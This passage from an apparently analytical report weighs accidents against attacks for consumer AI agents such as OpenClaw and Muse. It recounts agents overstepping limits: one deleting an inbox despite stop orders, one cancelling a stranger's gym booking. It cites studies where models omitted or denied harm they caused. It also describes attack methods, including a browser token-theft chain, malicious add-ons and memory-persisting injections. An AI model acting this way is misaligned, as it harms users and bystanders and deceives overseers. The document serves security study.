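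People who play down the risk can also have a commercial interest in doing so. The Google manager who called attacks rare works for a company that sells agents. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which had been blamed for years for insecure software, when they argued that most insecure users come to no harm. Other people have interests that could bias them in either direction. Darley, who thinks prompt injection gets too much attention, co-founded Geordie AI, an agent security company. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, told CBS News that he gives his own agents a fair bit of autonomy but monitors them with tools made by Gray Swan AI, the security company he founded.

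None of this makes anyone wrong, and F&H's arithmetic is the same whoever employed them. But when the only evidence is someone's opinion, it makes sense to give it more weight if it doesn't suit their employer. OpenAI has acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and that its defenses can't guarantee safety, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. Carlini worked at Anthropic, which sells the kind of model he warned would help criminals. On the other side, SC Media admitted that the threat was still mostly theoretical. Together, these concessions suggest that the flaw is real and lasting but had done little visible damage by the time they were made.

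### Three earlier warnings

Security companies have had the same reasons to sound the alarm for decades, and the alarms have turned out very differently.

The warnings about Windows worms were right. ILOVEYOU spread by email in 2000, and Code Red spread through Microsoft's web servers in 2001. In August 2002 the computer scientists Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver warned that a better-designed worm could infect most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about 15 minutes. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the machines vulnerable to it in ten minutes, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Nobody made any money from Slammer, so an analysis of criminals' profits would not have predicted it. But similar conditions didn't always lead to disaster. Florêncio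 and Herley point to Slapper, another worm of the period, which never did the damage people feared even though fewer than 40% of system administrators had installed the fix.

Forecasters were mostly wrong about smartphones. They predicted mass infection after Cabir, an experimental phone worm, appeared in 2004. Criminals have since written plenty of malicious apps, some of which steal from bank accounts, but after 22 years no worm has spread through the world's phones the way Slammer spread through its servers. Google estimated that in 2014 fewer than 1% of Android devices had a harmful app installed. In 2015, the researcher Joshua Drake showed that a single multimedia message could take over an Android phone, possibly before the owner had looked at the message. About 950 million phones had the flaw, known as Stagefright, but in 2017 Google still knew of no confirmed case of anyone using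 it against a real victim. Phones isolate apps from one another, and official stores screen them. Android also shuffles the layout of its memory, which made Stagefright unreliable to exploit. Herley cites this kind of shuffling as a defense that stops an attack from scaling.

Warnings about household devices took years to come true. In 2010 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University found more than 540,000 routers, cameras and other devices online that still had their factory passwords. The Mirai botnet, whose creators wanted to knock Minecraft servers offline, arrived six years later. It tried about 60 common logins and at its peak controlled about 600,000 devices. In October 2016 attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix. A camera holds little worth stealing, but attackers can use its internet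 connection against somebody else, a kind of crime that Florêncio and Herley left out.

Today's agents have some features in common with all three:

| System | Can strangers reach it? | Does a break-in stay contained? | Do fixes arrive automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows around 2000 | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Smartphones | Yes | Usually | Usually, though late on many Android phones |
| Household devices in 2016 | Yes | No | Rarely |
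| OpenClaw | Yes, if it reads mail or web pages | Not if it can run commands on the owner's computer | No, owners install them |
| Muse | Yes, if it reads mail or web pages | Partly, since each agent has its own virtual machine | Yes, Meta installs them |

Strangers could reach all of these systems, so that alone doesn't explain why phones did better. Containment and automatic fixes might explain it, although three famous cases are too few to be sure. In both respects, OpenClaw looks more like the devices that Mirai took over than like phones. An OpenClaw owner's computer is worth hijacking even if the owner has no money in the bank, and the owner may be months behind on updates.

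Muse is closer to a phone, and the sceptics' case is stronger there. But phones protect their owners largely by keeping apps away from each other's data, while people get an agent to move information between their mailbox, calendar and credit card. A virtual machine separates one user's Muse from another's, but it does not protect a user's credit card from a malicious email in that user's own mailbox.

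## The case that agents' own mistakes will do most of the harm

Reversible payments and a shortage of money mules may deter criminals, but they don't prevent accidents. Suppose a personal agent makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 tasks, an invented rate. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gave it one task a day, it would make about 250 costly mistakes a day, even with no attackers.

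People who take this third view expect consumer agents to do harm mostly by exceeding or misreading what their users asked for. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist argues in Mint that developers train agents to find creative ways to reach a goal, and that the web is full of badly secured sites where a shortcut may amount to a break-in. Agents also make plain mistakes, and the columnist expects users to bear the consequences, as Matt Robb did when he got a bad rating because of how Muse handled his keyboard sale.

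### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her mailbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. On the real one, the agent wrote "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for emails on a list to keep, according to screenshots described in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. Yue sent several orders to stop from her phone, but the agent carried on. It had trashed or archived hundreds of emails by the time she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

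Yue blames a process called compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, and everything the agent reads counts toward the limit. When the agent reaches that limit, its software replaces older material with a less detailed summary, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue had given her order in the chat, so the summary could omit it but keep the task of clearing the inbox. A rule in the agent's memory file would have survived, and the agent saved one there after the incident.

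Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. Her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of whether the agent had forgotten it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one. A message containing only the word "stop" would have halted the agent, but Yue never sent one. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* calls this odd and raises the possibility that the story isn't real. If the story is real, the damage may have been modest, since people can usually recover mail from the trash.

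### The cancelled gym booking

Andrew Bird's AI agent harmed someone who wasn't using it. In April, Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked OpenClaw, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, to book a pilates class that was often full, according to a BBC report republished by Sigmalive as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had removed the person in first place as a test, so he was now third.

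The gym's software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but it let anyone cancel anyone else's place. Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, because it didn't have the permission needed to put the stranger back, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software's supplier, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

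Accounts differ on whether Bird prompted the cancellation. According to The Next Web, the Australian broadcaster ABC, which broke the story in August, reported that the first cancellation came before Bird's question. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* puts the question first. The security researcher Florian Roth blames Bird for asking for something the gym gave its members no legitimate way to do, but that criticism is much weaker if the agent had already acted.

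The only evidence for the episode is Bird's word and the messages he kept. He sells AI products, has deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to talk to the BBC. Some commenters on Bruce Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) didn't believe any of Bird's story, though Schneier, a well-known security expert, did.

### What ROGUE-AI counted

ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, is the best attempt to find out how typical such cases are. It collects reports of agent incidents and reruns some of them as experiments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) counts an event as an incident if an agent built on a language model took an action through a tool, and that action either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. The event must also have been first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. This definition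 covers much more than realized harm, because it includes AI companies' own tests and attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products.

AI agents did most of the searching and found 253 incidents over six rounds. Another agent compared each incident with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's account or a security advisory. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

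That left 244 verified incidents. The researchers then kept only those in which the agent itself chose the harmful action and which they could reproduce without training a model. The 199 that qualified break down like this:

| Kind of evidence | Incidents | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 with no attacker, 2 prompt injections, 8 other attacks |
| Attacks demonstrated on real products | 89 | 76 prompt injections, 12 other attacks, 1 with no attacker |
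| AI companies' own tests | 28 | Nearly all with no attacker |
| Attack campaigns in threat reports | 10 | Attacks on agents |

Most reported harm comes from agents that nobody was attacking, although researchers mostly demonstrate prompt injection. The most common real-world harm was lost data, which occurred in 32 of the 72 cases. In 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. In 21, it did roughly what its user had asked but took a drastic step that a person would have needed approval to take. One agent with a cryptocurrency wallet got the units wrong and sent a stranger tokens worth $441,000.

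Cases with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while cases with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. However, by subtraction, about 27 of the 90 no-attacker cases came from companies' own tests, and several AI companies disclosed such cases in the summer of 2026. Many more people were also using agents, so the chance that any one agent would make a serious mistake may not have risen.

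### Rebuilding an accident with and without its cause

News reports can be wrong about the cause of an incident, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in offline simulations with fake data. In their main example, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

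In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demonstration app. A good programmer would run the app's tests afterwards to check the repair, but the tests begin by recreating a table in the live database, which deletes 1,206 records. The researchers also built a *matched control*, a copy that differs only in that the tests use a temporary database, so an agent can do the same work there without causing harm.

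The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves, rather than comparing cases that happened to differ. In the Replit example, the five models tested wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it, so τ is roughly 0.5 for the group. τ varied a lot between models, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further sessions.

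Across all 108 replications, some of which rebuilt the same incident in different ways, the models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of those without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards contributed to the harm. A program checked the files, mail and accounts afterwards for harm, because the agents couldn't be relied on to report it. In 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

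The paper reports reproducing the harm in 89% of replications, but the five current models did so in only a little over half. The researchers reproduced it in 23 more by using older or weaker models, and in another 16 by changing the set-up, for instance by giving the agent more turns. Some of these are mistakes that current models no longer make. Yue's inbox may be one, since GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions of that replication.

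Other mistakes persist. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, once reorganized a user's documents after Apple's iCloud had moved them off the computer and left empty placeholder files behind. It copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. The researchers gave the same job to two finished coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and both lost the files in every session. Neither did harm in the nine other destructive cases the researchers tried.

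The results also let one compare accidents with attacks. These are the shares of sessions that ended in harm:

| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious add-ons and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

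Every model did more harm with no attacker than when it met planted instructions, as Wang and colleagues stress, though DeepSeek did only slightly more. But counting all types of attack, attacks did more harm than accidents on three of the five models. Malicious add-ons did by far the most harm, partly because some of them do their damage as soon as an agent uses them, however careful the model is.

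The low figures for planted instructions may also make the models look safer than they are. Twelve of the replications reused published attacks on real products, which worked in 2 of 180 sessions. Companies have had time to train their models against them. A real attacker would write a new one, whereas the things that lead agents into their own mistakes, such as a shared database or an iCloud placeholder, don't adapt to get around training.

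### What reduced the harm

To see what might have prevented the accidents, the researchers took the replications each model failed most often, most of which involved no attacker, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions that still ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| An irrelevant note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
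| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit case, the most effective note told the agent that running the tests would destroy the live database. Repeating the rule did much less, which suggests that firmly telling an agent to be careful is a weak way to control it. A model reviewed 164 harmful sessions from two of the agents and found none in which the agent had named the danger before acting, although in 64 the agent had already read something that contained evidence of it.

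The researchers could write the warning because they had built the hazard. Nobody designs the hazards in a real mailbox, so nobody has the same knowledge to write a warning from. More general safeguards did even better than the warning. In the ordinary tests, software that tracked where data came from stopped all the harm, and so did asking a user to confirm risky actions.

But the simulated user in these tests approved only what the task required. Real people are less attentive, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Having to ask for approval can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks when it had to ask and 94 of 234 when it had no safeguard, although the other four models finished a larger share when they had to ask.

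### How far the count carries over to consumer agents

Accidents clearly outnumber attacks among the reported cases of harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate catalog, lists 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which caused actual harm. It's much less clear that accidents do most of the harm overall, because people are more likely to notice accidents than attacks. Yue watched her emails disappear, but someone whose agent sends a bank statement to a stranger may never find out, and a hidden instruction may leave no trace.

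ROGUE-AI's 72 cases of harm in the wild consist of 62 accidents and ten attacks. If an accident is 6.2 times as likely as an attack to reach the public record, the two are actually equally common. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but a factor of six doesn't seem far-fetched for attacks that quietly steal data. For prompt injection alone to be as common as accidents, the factor would have to be 31, which is harder to believe.

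Counting incidents also gives losing a place in a pilates class the same weight as losing $441,000 in tokens. A tampered release of a popular program could reach thousands of people and still count as one incident. The third view is that agents' own mistakes will do most of the *harm*, but Wang and colleagues didn't add up the losses.

Personal assistants account for 15 of the 199 incidents, or 7.5%, compared with 67 for coding agents. Nine of those 15 involved planted instructions, so at most about six of the 62 accidents in the wild can have involved a personal assistant. Adding browser agents and agents that pay or trade gives a broader group of 42 incidents, of which 25 involved planted instructions. Many of these were presumably demonstrations, so they don't show that consumers suffer more from attacks, but the figures do show that the 62 accidents largely involved other kinds of agent,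 especially coding agents. Of the 23 cases of harm in the wild in which an agent acted on the wrong thing, at least 19 involved coding agents. Few consumers have a live database for an agent to delete, but many have files they could lose, such as family photographs.

The inclusion rules may also leave out some attacks. An incident qualifies only if the agent chose the action that did the harm. If an add-on persuades a user to install a password-stealing program by hand, the theft may not count, even though the user installed the add-on for the agent. An intruder taking over an agent through an unprotected control panel wouldn't count either. The 72 incidents also exclude the ten campaigns from threat reports. Even if all ten had harmed someone and were counted, accidents would still outnumber attacks 62 to 20, so only a large number of missing attacks could reverse the result.

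For personal agents, the third view rests on a handful of cases and a sensible argument, the argument being the stronger of the two. Current models resist many known injections but still miss ordinary hazards, and people give them more to do each month. However, models are also getting better at avoiding accidents. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

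### Whether an accident is a security incident

Some people would object that Yue's inbox doesn't belong in a discussion of security, because security is about adversaries and an agent that deletes the wrong thing is simply a bad product. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report AI security incidents, finds relatively few documented incidents in its discussion of attacks on AI systems and agents. Including accidents makes the list much longer. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts Yue's misfortune with some amusement, then treats badly secured OpenClaw installations as the serious matter.

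Official bodies have defined incidents more loosely. The day after the ABC's story, the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), which advises the country on cyber security, published guidance on the gym case. It described the risk as specification gaming, in which an agent meets a goal through a loophole its user wouldn't have wanted it to use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident even more broadly, as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They treat prompt injections and misunderstood requests as different causes of the same kind of event.

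The gym case shows why intent is a poor way to separate accidents from security incidents. Bird did not intend the deletion, but an outsider's program still found a hole in the gym's system and used it to delete a customer's reservation. The gym would have had to fix the same hole if Bird had been a vandal. Intent does matter in law. Australia's computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorized, and no regulator or police force has publicly called the episode an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

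Some of these cases were also more deliberate than the word "accident" suggests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by a research group that evaluates AI models, scores 44 events by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to conceal this. Of these, 25 have elements of both, a combination that security teams already worry about in employees.

There is a good case for calling both accidents and attacks security incidents, as long as they are also counted separately. Accidents probably rise roughly in line with use, while attacks can jump when criminals find a profitable method. A combined total could hide a wave of attacks. For example, if accidents stayed at 62 and attacks tripled from 10 to 30, the total would rise by only 28%.

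## Known flaws in OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw has been public for just over a year, longer than its big rivals, and many owners gave it their email and passwords despite clear warnings. If attackers are going to target consumer agents in large numbers, OpenClaw's owners should be among the first to suffer. Researchers have found hundreds of flaws in it and criminals have attacked it, but there are few confirmed victims. Its two best-known mishaps, the deleted inbox and the cancelled gym booking, involved no attacker.

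### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the owner's computer or a rented server. When the owner sends a message through WhatsApp or Telegram, the gateway adds the chat history, skills and a list of permitted tools, then passes everything to the model, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). Spira and colleagues note that a typical installation lets the agent run commands, use files and send data over the internet from the start. The agent can also begin a task by itself when something it monitors changes.

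The agent's settings, memory and skills are text files on the owner's machine, according to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*. Both the owner and the agent can easily read and edit them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* adds that the owner's API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to services, were stored in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. Owners can get new skills from ClawHub, where people share skills they have written.

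OpenClaw's developers assume that everything on the machine belongs to one trusted person. *OpenClaw Security Guide*, by the blogger Dragos, explains that two people who share a gateway can, by design, see each other's conversations and keys. Plugins, which are code add-ons, have the same permissions as OpenClaw itself. This design is reasonable for a hobby project with one user, but an intruder who gets in anywhere can usually reach everything.

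### Control panels left open to the internet

Owners can chat with the agent and change its settings through a control panel, a web page that normally opens only on the computer running the gateway. Many owners rent a server and want to reach the panel from anywhere. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Bitsight's João Cruz, describes two shortcuts they take. One is to use a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards them to the panel. The gateway then treats visitors as local users and may let them in without a password. The other is to switch off a check on which device is connecting. Visitors still need a password, but OpenClaw accepted one as short as "a".

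Published counts of exposed panels range from about 20,000 to over 600,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early figure, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later one from the same scanner. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports the first day of a different scan. The total on that scan's dashboard soon passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The highest figures come from *ASTELD* (2026) and FeedBagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*.

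| Source | Date (2026) | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Panels with one of the agent's two earlier names in the page title |
| Cruz | January 27 to February 8 | over 30,000 | Every instance that answered on the usual port on any of 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard | early February | over 40,000 | Instances found in the first 24 hours |
| SecurityScorecard | later in February | over 135,000 | Total on a live dashboard |
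| CyberDesserts | March 31 | 63,070 | Live instances in Censys' data, identified by their software |
| *ASTELD* | late March | over 500,000 | "Internet-facing" instances |
| FeedBagel | undated | 605,904 | Entries on a public list |

Cruz's total includes agents that their owners switched off before the 13 days ended. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* reports that SecurityScorecard's first 40,214 instances were at only 28,663 internet addresses, so some machines were presumably counted more than once. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports that the public list records whether each panel requires a login, which suggests that the list's total includes panels a stranger can't use.

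Exposure probably rose as more people installed OpenClaw, but the counts from Censys and SecurityScorecard can't show by how much. Censys' count nearly tripled between January and March, but the January search looked for words in a page title and the March one for the software itself. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% in six weeks, but it compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with a different company's count, Censys' 63,070.

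Most of the exposed panels that Censys could reach still required an access token. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 98.6% of instances on cloud or hosting services, so few were on family computers.

MITRE (2026), an American research organization that catalogs attacks on AI, reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed panels, obtained credentials for connected applications and used an agent's chat window to gain full control of the container it ran in. The researcher seems to have done this on strangers' agents rather than a test copy. The owners would have been wise to treat their credentials as stolen, even if nobody misused them.

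Outsiders then tried to break in, and researchers observed some of the attempts with honeypots, decoys that record attacks. Cruz quotes the operator of one that drew its first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway directly. Other honeypots recorded less activity. SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 searches for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools in about five weeks. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) lists 88 events on one day in May, all but one generic probes, and Brine recorded only two on a day in June.

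The closest figure to a victim count comes from SecurityScorecard, which found that 549 exposed instances had links to earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Such a link doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard also predicted that somebody would build a botnet from exposed agents, but it didn't report finding one. Some databases don't clearly separate exposure from harm. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry with a summary marked as AI-generated, treats 1,800 exposed instances as an incident with "significant data breaches and property harm".

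At the end of January, OpenClaw removed the option of running the gateway with no password. The gateway no longer starts if other machines can reach it and the owner hasn't set a password or token.

### Software bugs that let a website take over an agent

Keeping the panel off the internet doesn't fully protect it, because the owner's own browser can still open it. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst found a flaw that used the browser as a bridge:

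1. The owner clicks a malicious link, which opens the control panel and gives it the address of the attacker's server.
2. The panel saves that address as its gateway and connects to it automatically.
3. In connecting, it sends the owner's access token to the attacker.
4. The attacker uses the token to control the owner's real gateway.

The gateway also failed to check which website was connecting to it, according to Briefly's *OpenClaw ecosystem still suffering severe security issues*. A hostile page could send commands through the victim's browser, even to an agent that outsiders could not reach directly. The exploit was demonstrated, and OpenClaw fixed the flaw before Levin published the details on February 1. The panel now asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address.

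ClawJacked was another flaw that let a website take over a local agent, here by getting past the gateway's login. A patch is available, but the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported that many installations still ran insecure versions. It mentioned no victims.

Slow updating limits every fix. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, 78% of exposed panels still showed one of the agent's earlier names, more than a week after it was renamed OpenClaw. Most were probably still open to Levin's attack.

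These were two flaws among hundreds. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or formal notices of a flaw, between January 31 and April 15. OpenClaw says that by the end of April it had received 1,309 reports, published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports submitted as critical. Steinberger complains that many reports show only the agent running commands, which it was built to do.

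He has a point, since public projects now get many plausible security reports that describe nothing exploitable. But OpenClaw decides which reports are valid, and its rules exclude some problems that could harm its users, including HalluSquatting.

Dragos lists 300 published advisories as of November, fewer than OpenClaw had published by April, so the list can't be complete. It does show the same type of flaw recurring across releases, a way around the rules that decide which commands need the owner's approval. This pattern matters more than the total because many owners rely on approval. None of these totals measures how many people attackers harmed.

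### Malicious add-ons

Criminals have tried to attack OpenClaw users through ClawHub. In February, researchers audited 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious, according to Dragos. The malicious skills looked like ordinary tools. The best-documented one posed as a research assistant and contained a hidden command that downloaded a hostile program to a Mac and ran it. Some also contained a fake Windows installer or a hidden connection that gave the attacker remote access.

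Some malicious skills delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, which copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to a Trend Micro report cited in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). Such a skill only has to fool the model until the malware is running, because the malware can then steal from the computer without the agent's help.

Auth0 reports over 800 malicious skills later in February, roughly 20% of the market. That implies about 4,000 skills in all, so the second count found more malware but also covered a larger market. CyberDesserts cites the security company Snyk, which found a risk of prompt injection in 36% of skills, though a skill can carry that risk without its author meaning any harm. Many malicious listings can also come from the same criminals, as with the 341, which belonged to one coordinated campaign.

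Each malicious listing was an attempted theft, but neither Dragos nor Auth0 says how many people lost anything. ClawHub's download figures are a poor guide to the number of victims. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the median skill had 515 downloads in June, but 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Scripts and security scanners may well account for many of those downloads. A person who downloaded a malicious skill also had to use it, on the right type of computer, before it could steal anything. Hundreds of these skills were available for weeks, so someone was very likely robbed, but the number of victims could be a dozen or several thousand.

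### Whether screening has reduced malicious listings

ClawHub didn't filter or moderate uploads at first, according to Kaspersky. After the February campaign, it introduced automated audits, with verdicts from "Pass" to "Malicious", and moderators who can hide listings or ban their authors. Skills listed from outside sources carry a notice that ClawHub hasn't scanned them.

The market then nearly doubled in 91 days. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June. About 85% of the skills they could analyze contained signs of a sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network. Useful tools normally have such abilities, so a scanner can't just block every skill that has them.

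ClawHub uses three scanners. One is a language model, one checks the files for suspicious patterns without running them (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus products. They disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, and all three flagged only 446. To find out which was right, two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They decided that 69 deserved a closer look by a person. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they had drawn the sample:

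| Scanner | Problem skills that it flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had. A skill could be flagged for careless handling of private data, so these aren't malware rates. The 276 skills may also not be typical, because their files hadn't changed since March. Still, the results show that a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

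False alarms also create work for OpenClaw's team. In one month, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

We don't know whether all this has reduced malicious listings, because Xiong and Zhang didn't repeat the February audit, which found that 12% of skills were malicious. In June, VirusTotal labelled 210 of about 62,000 skills malicious, or 0.3%. The share has probably fallen, but the two figures are hard to compare because VirusTotal misses a lot and the market in June was more than 20 times the size of the February sample. Even if all 341 malicious skills found in February had stayed up and nobody had added another, their share would have dropped to about 0.5%.

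### Prompt injection that persists in memory

A planted instruction that gets into an agent's memory can outlast the email that carried it, and OpenClaw's rules treat memory files as trusted. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) argues that instructions hidden in a skill could also get into memory, though it describes no case of this happening.

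One built-in feature made it easier for an attacker to keep control of the agent. It could replace the file containing the agent's standing instructions with an alternative version. The feature was off by default, but an attacker with a working prompt injection could have written the alternative file and switched it on. The agent would then have followed the attacker's instructions without any notice to the owner. The developers removed the feature in February, after researchers pointed out the danger.

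The recorded demonstrations are of simpler attacks. Rekt News reports that a researcher got an agent to reveal a private key within five minutes by sending it an email. A Tenable researcher posted requests on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether agents there would run a command, and had "minimal success". *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off the agents' guardrails and given the agents broad access to the machine. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but an owner in a hurry can set up an agent the same way.

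None of these accounts describes an owner harmed by a planted memory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never connect a strange payment in June with an email from April. Unlike Dots users, owners can open the memory files and delete a planted line, but they have to think to check.

### What owners and developers reported

If attackers were robbing many OpenClaw users, some victims would presumably complain online. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The study also started with 358 issues labelled as security problems on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180. Developers had closed 137 of those.

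They matched these reports to a standard list of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. About 35% concerned access, such as open panels or agents with too many permissions. Another 18% involved exposed private data, 17% involved untrusted input (including prompt injection), and 12% involved unsafe code (including malicious add-ons).

The 521 weaknesses are not a count of attacks, because one post can contain several weaknesses and Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit them. Some posts pass on news, like one about 900 exposed gateways, and the post behind the paper's title describes what a malicious email *could* do. Two of the quoted posts describe agents misbehaving with no sign of an attacker. One agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, and another got stuck in a loop overnight and used about 2 million tokens, the units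 AI companies use to charge for text. According to another post, developers installed something that quietly took their passwords and keys. That would be actual harm if true, but the researchers didn't verify it.

About 0.6% of the posts were about security. That share could be low because there were few victims or because victims never noticed, and people who post on Reddit aren't a random sample of owners.

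### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on August 30, after nearly seven weeks without an update. By Dragos's count, the release fixed 153 published flaws, more than any other on the list. OpenClaw published 225 advisories on September 11, presumably covering most of those flaws, so owners had 12 days to update before the descriptions came out. But anyone could study the fixes in the public code sooner.

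OpenClaw's announcement is mostly about convenience. New users can connect an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish setting up the agent by talking to it. Several people can also work with one agent in a shared session. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that chat sessions and transcripts moved from files into a database. This does not change who can read them.

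The defaults improved less. Owners still have to turn on the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the machine, and OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the secrets it stores on disk. The program was designed for one trusted person, and its shared sessions lack network or file-system barriers. Version 2.0 also removed much of the difficulty that Steinberger had defended in March, so new owners are likely to know less about the risks than the people who installed OpenClaw in January.

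## Known flaws in Muse, Instinct and other company-run agents

People who use Muse, Instinct or Dots avoid many of OpenClaw's problems because they have no server to secure. But they are trusting a single company that has access to a very large number of mailboxes.

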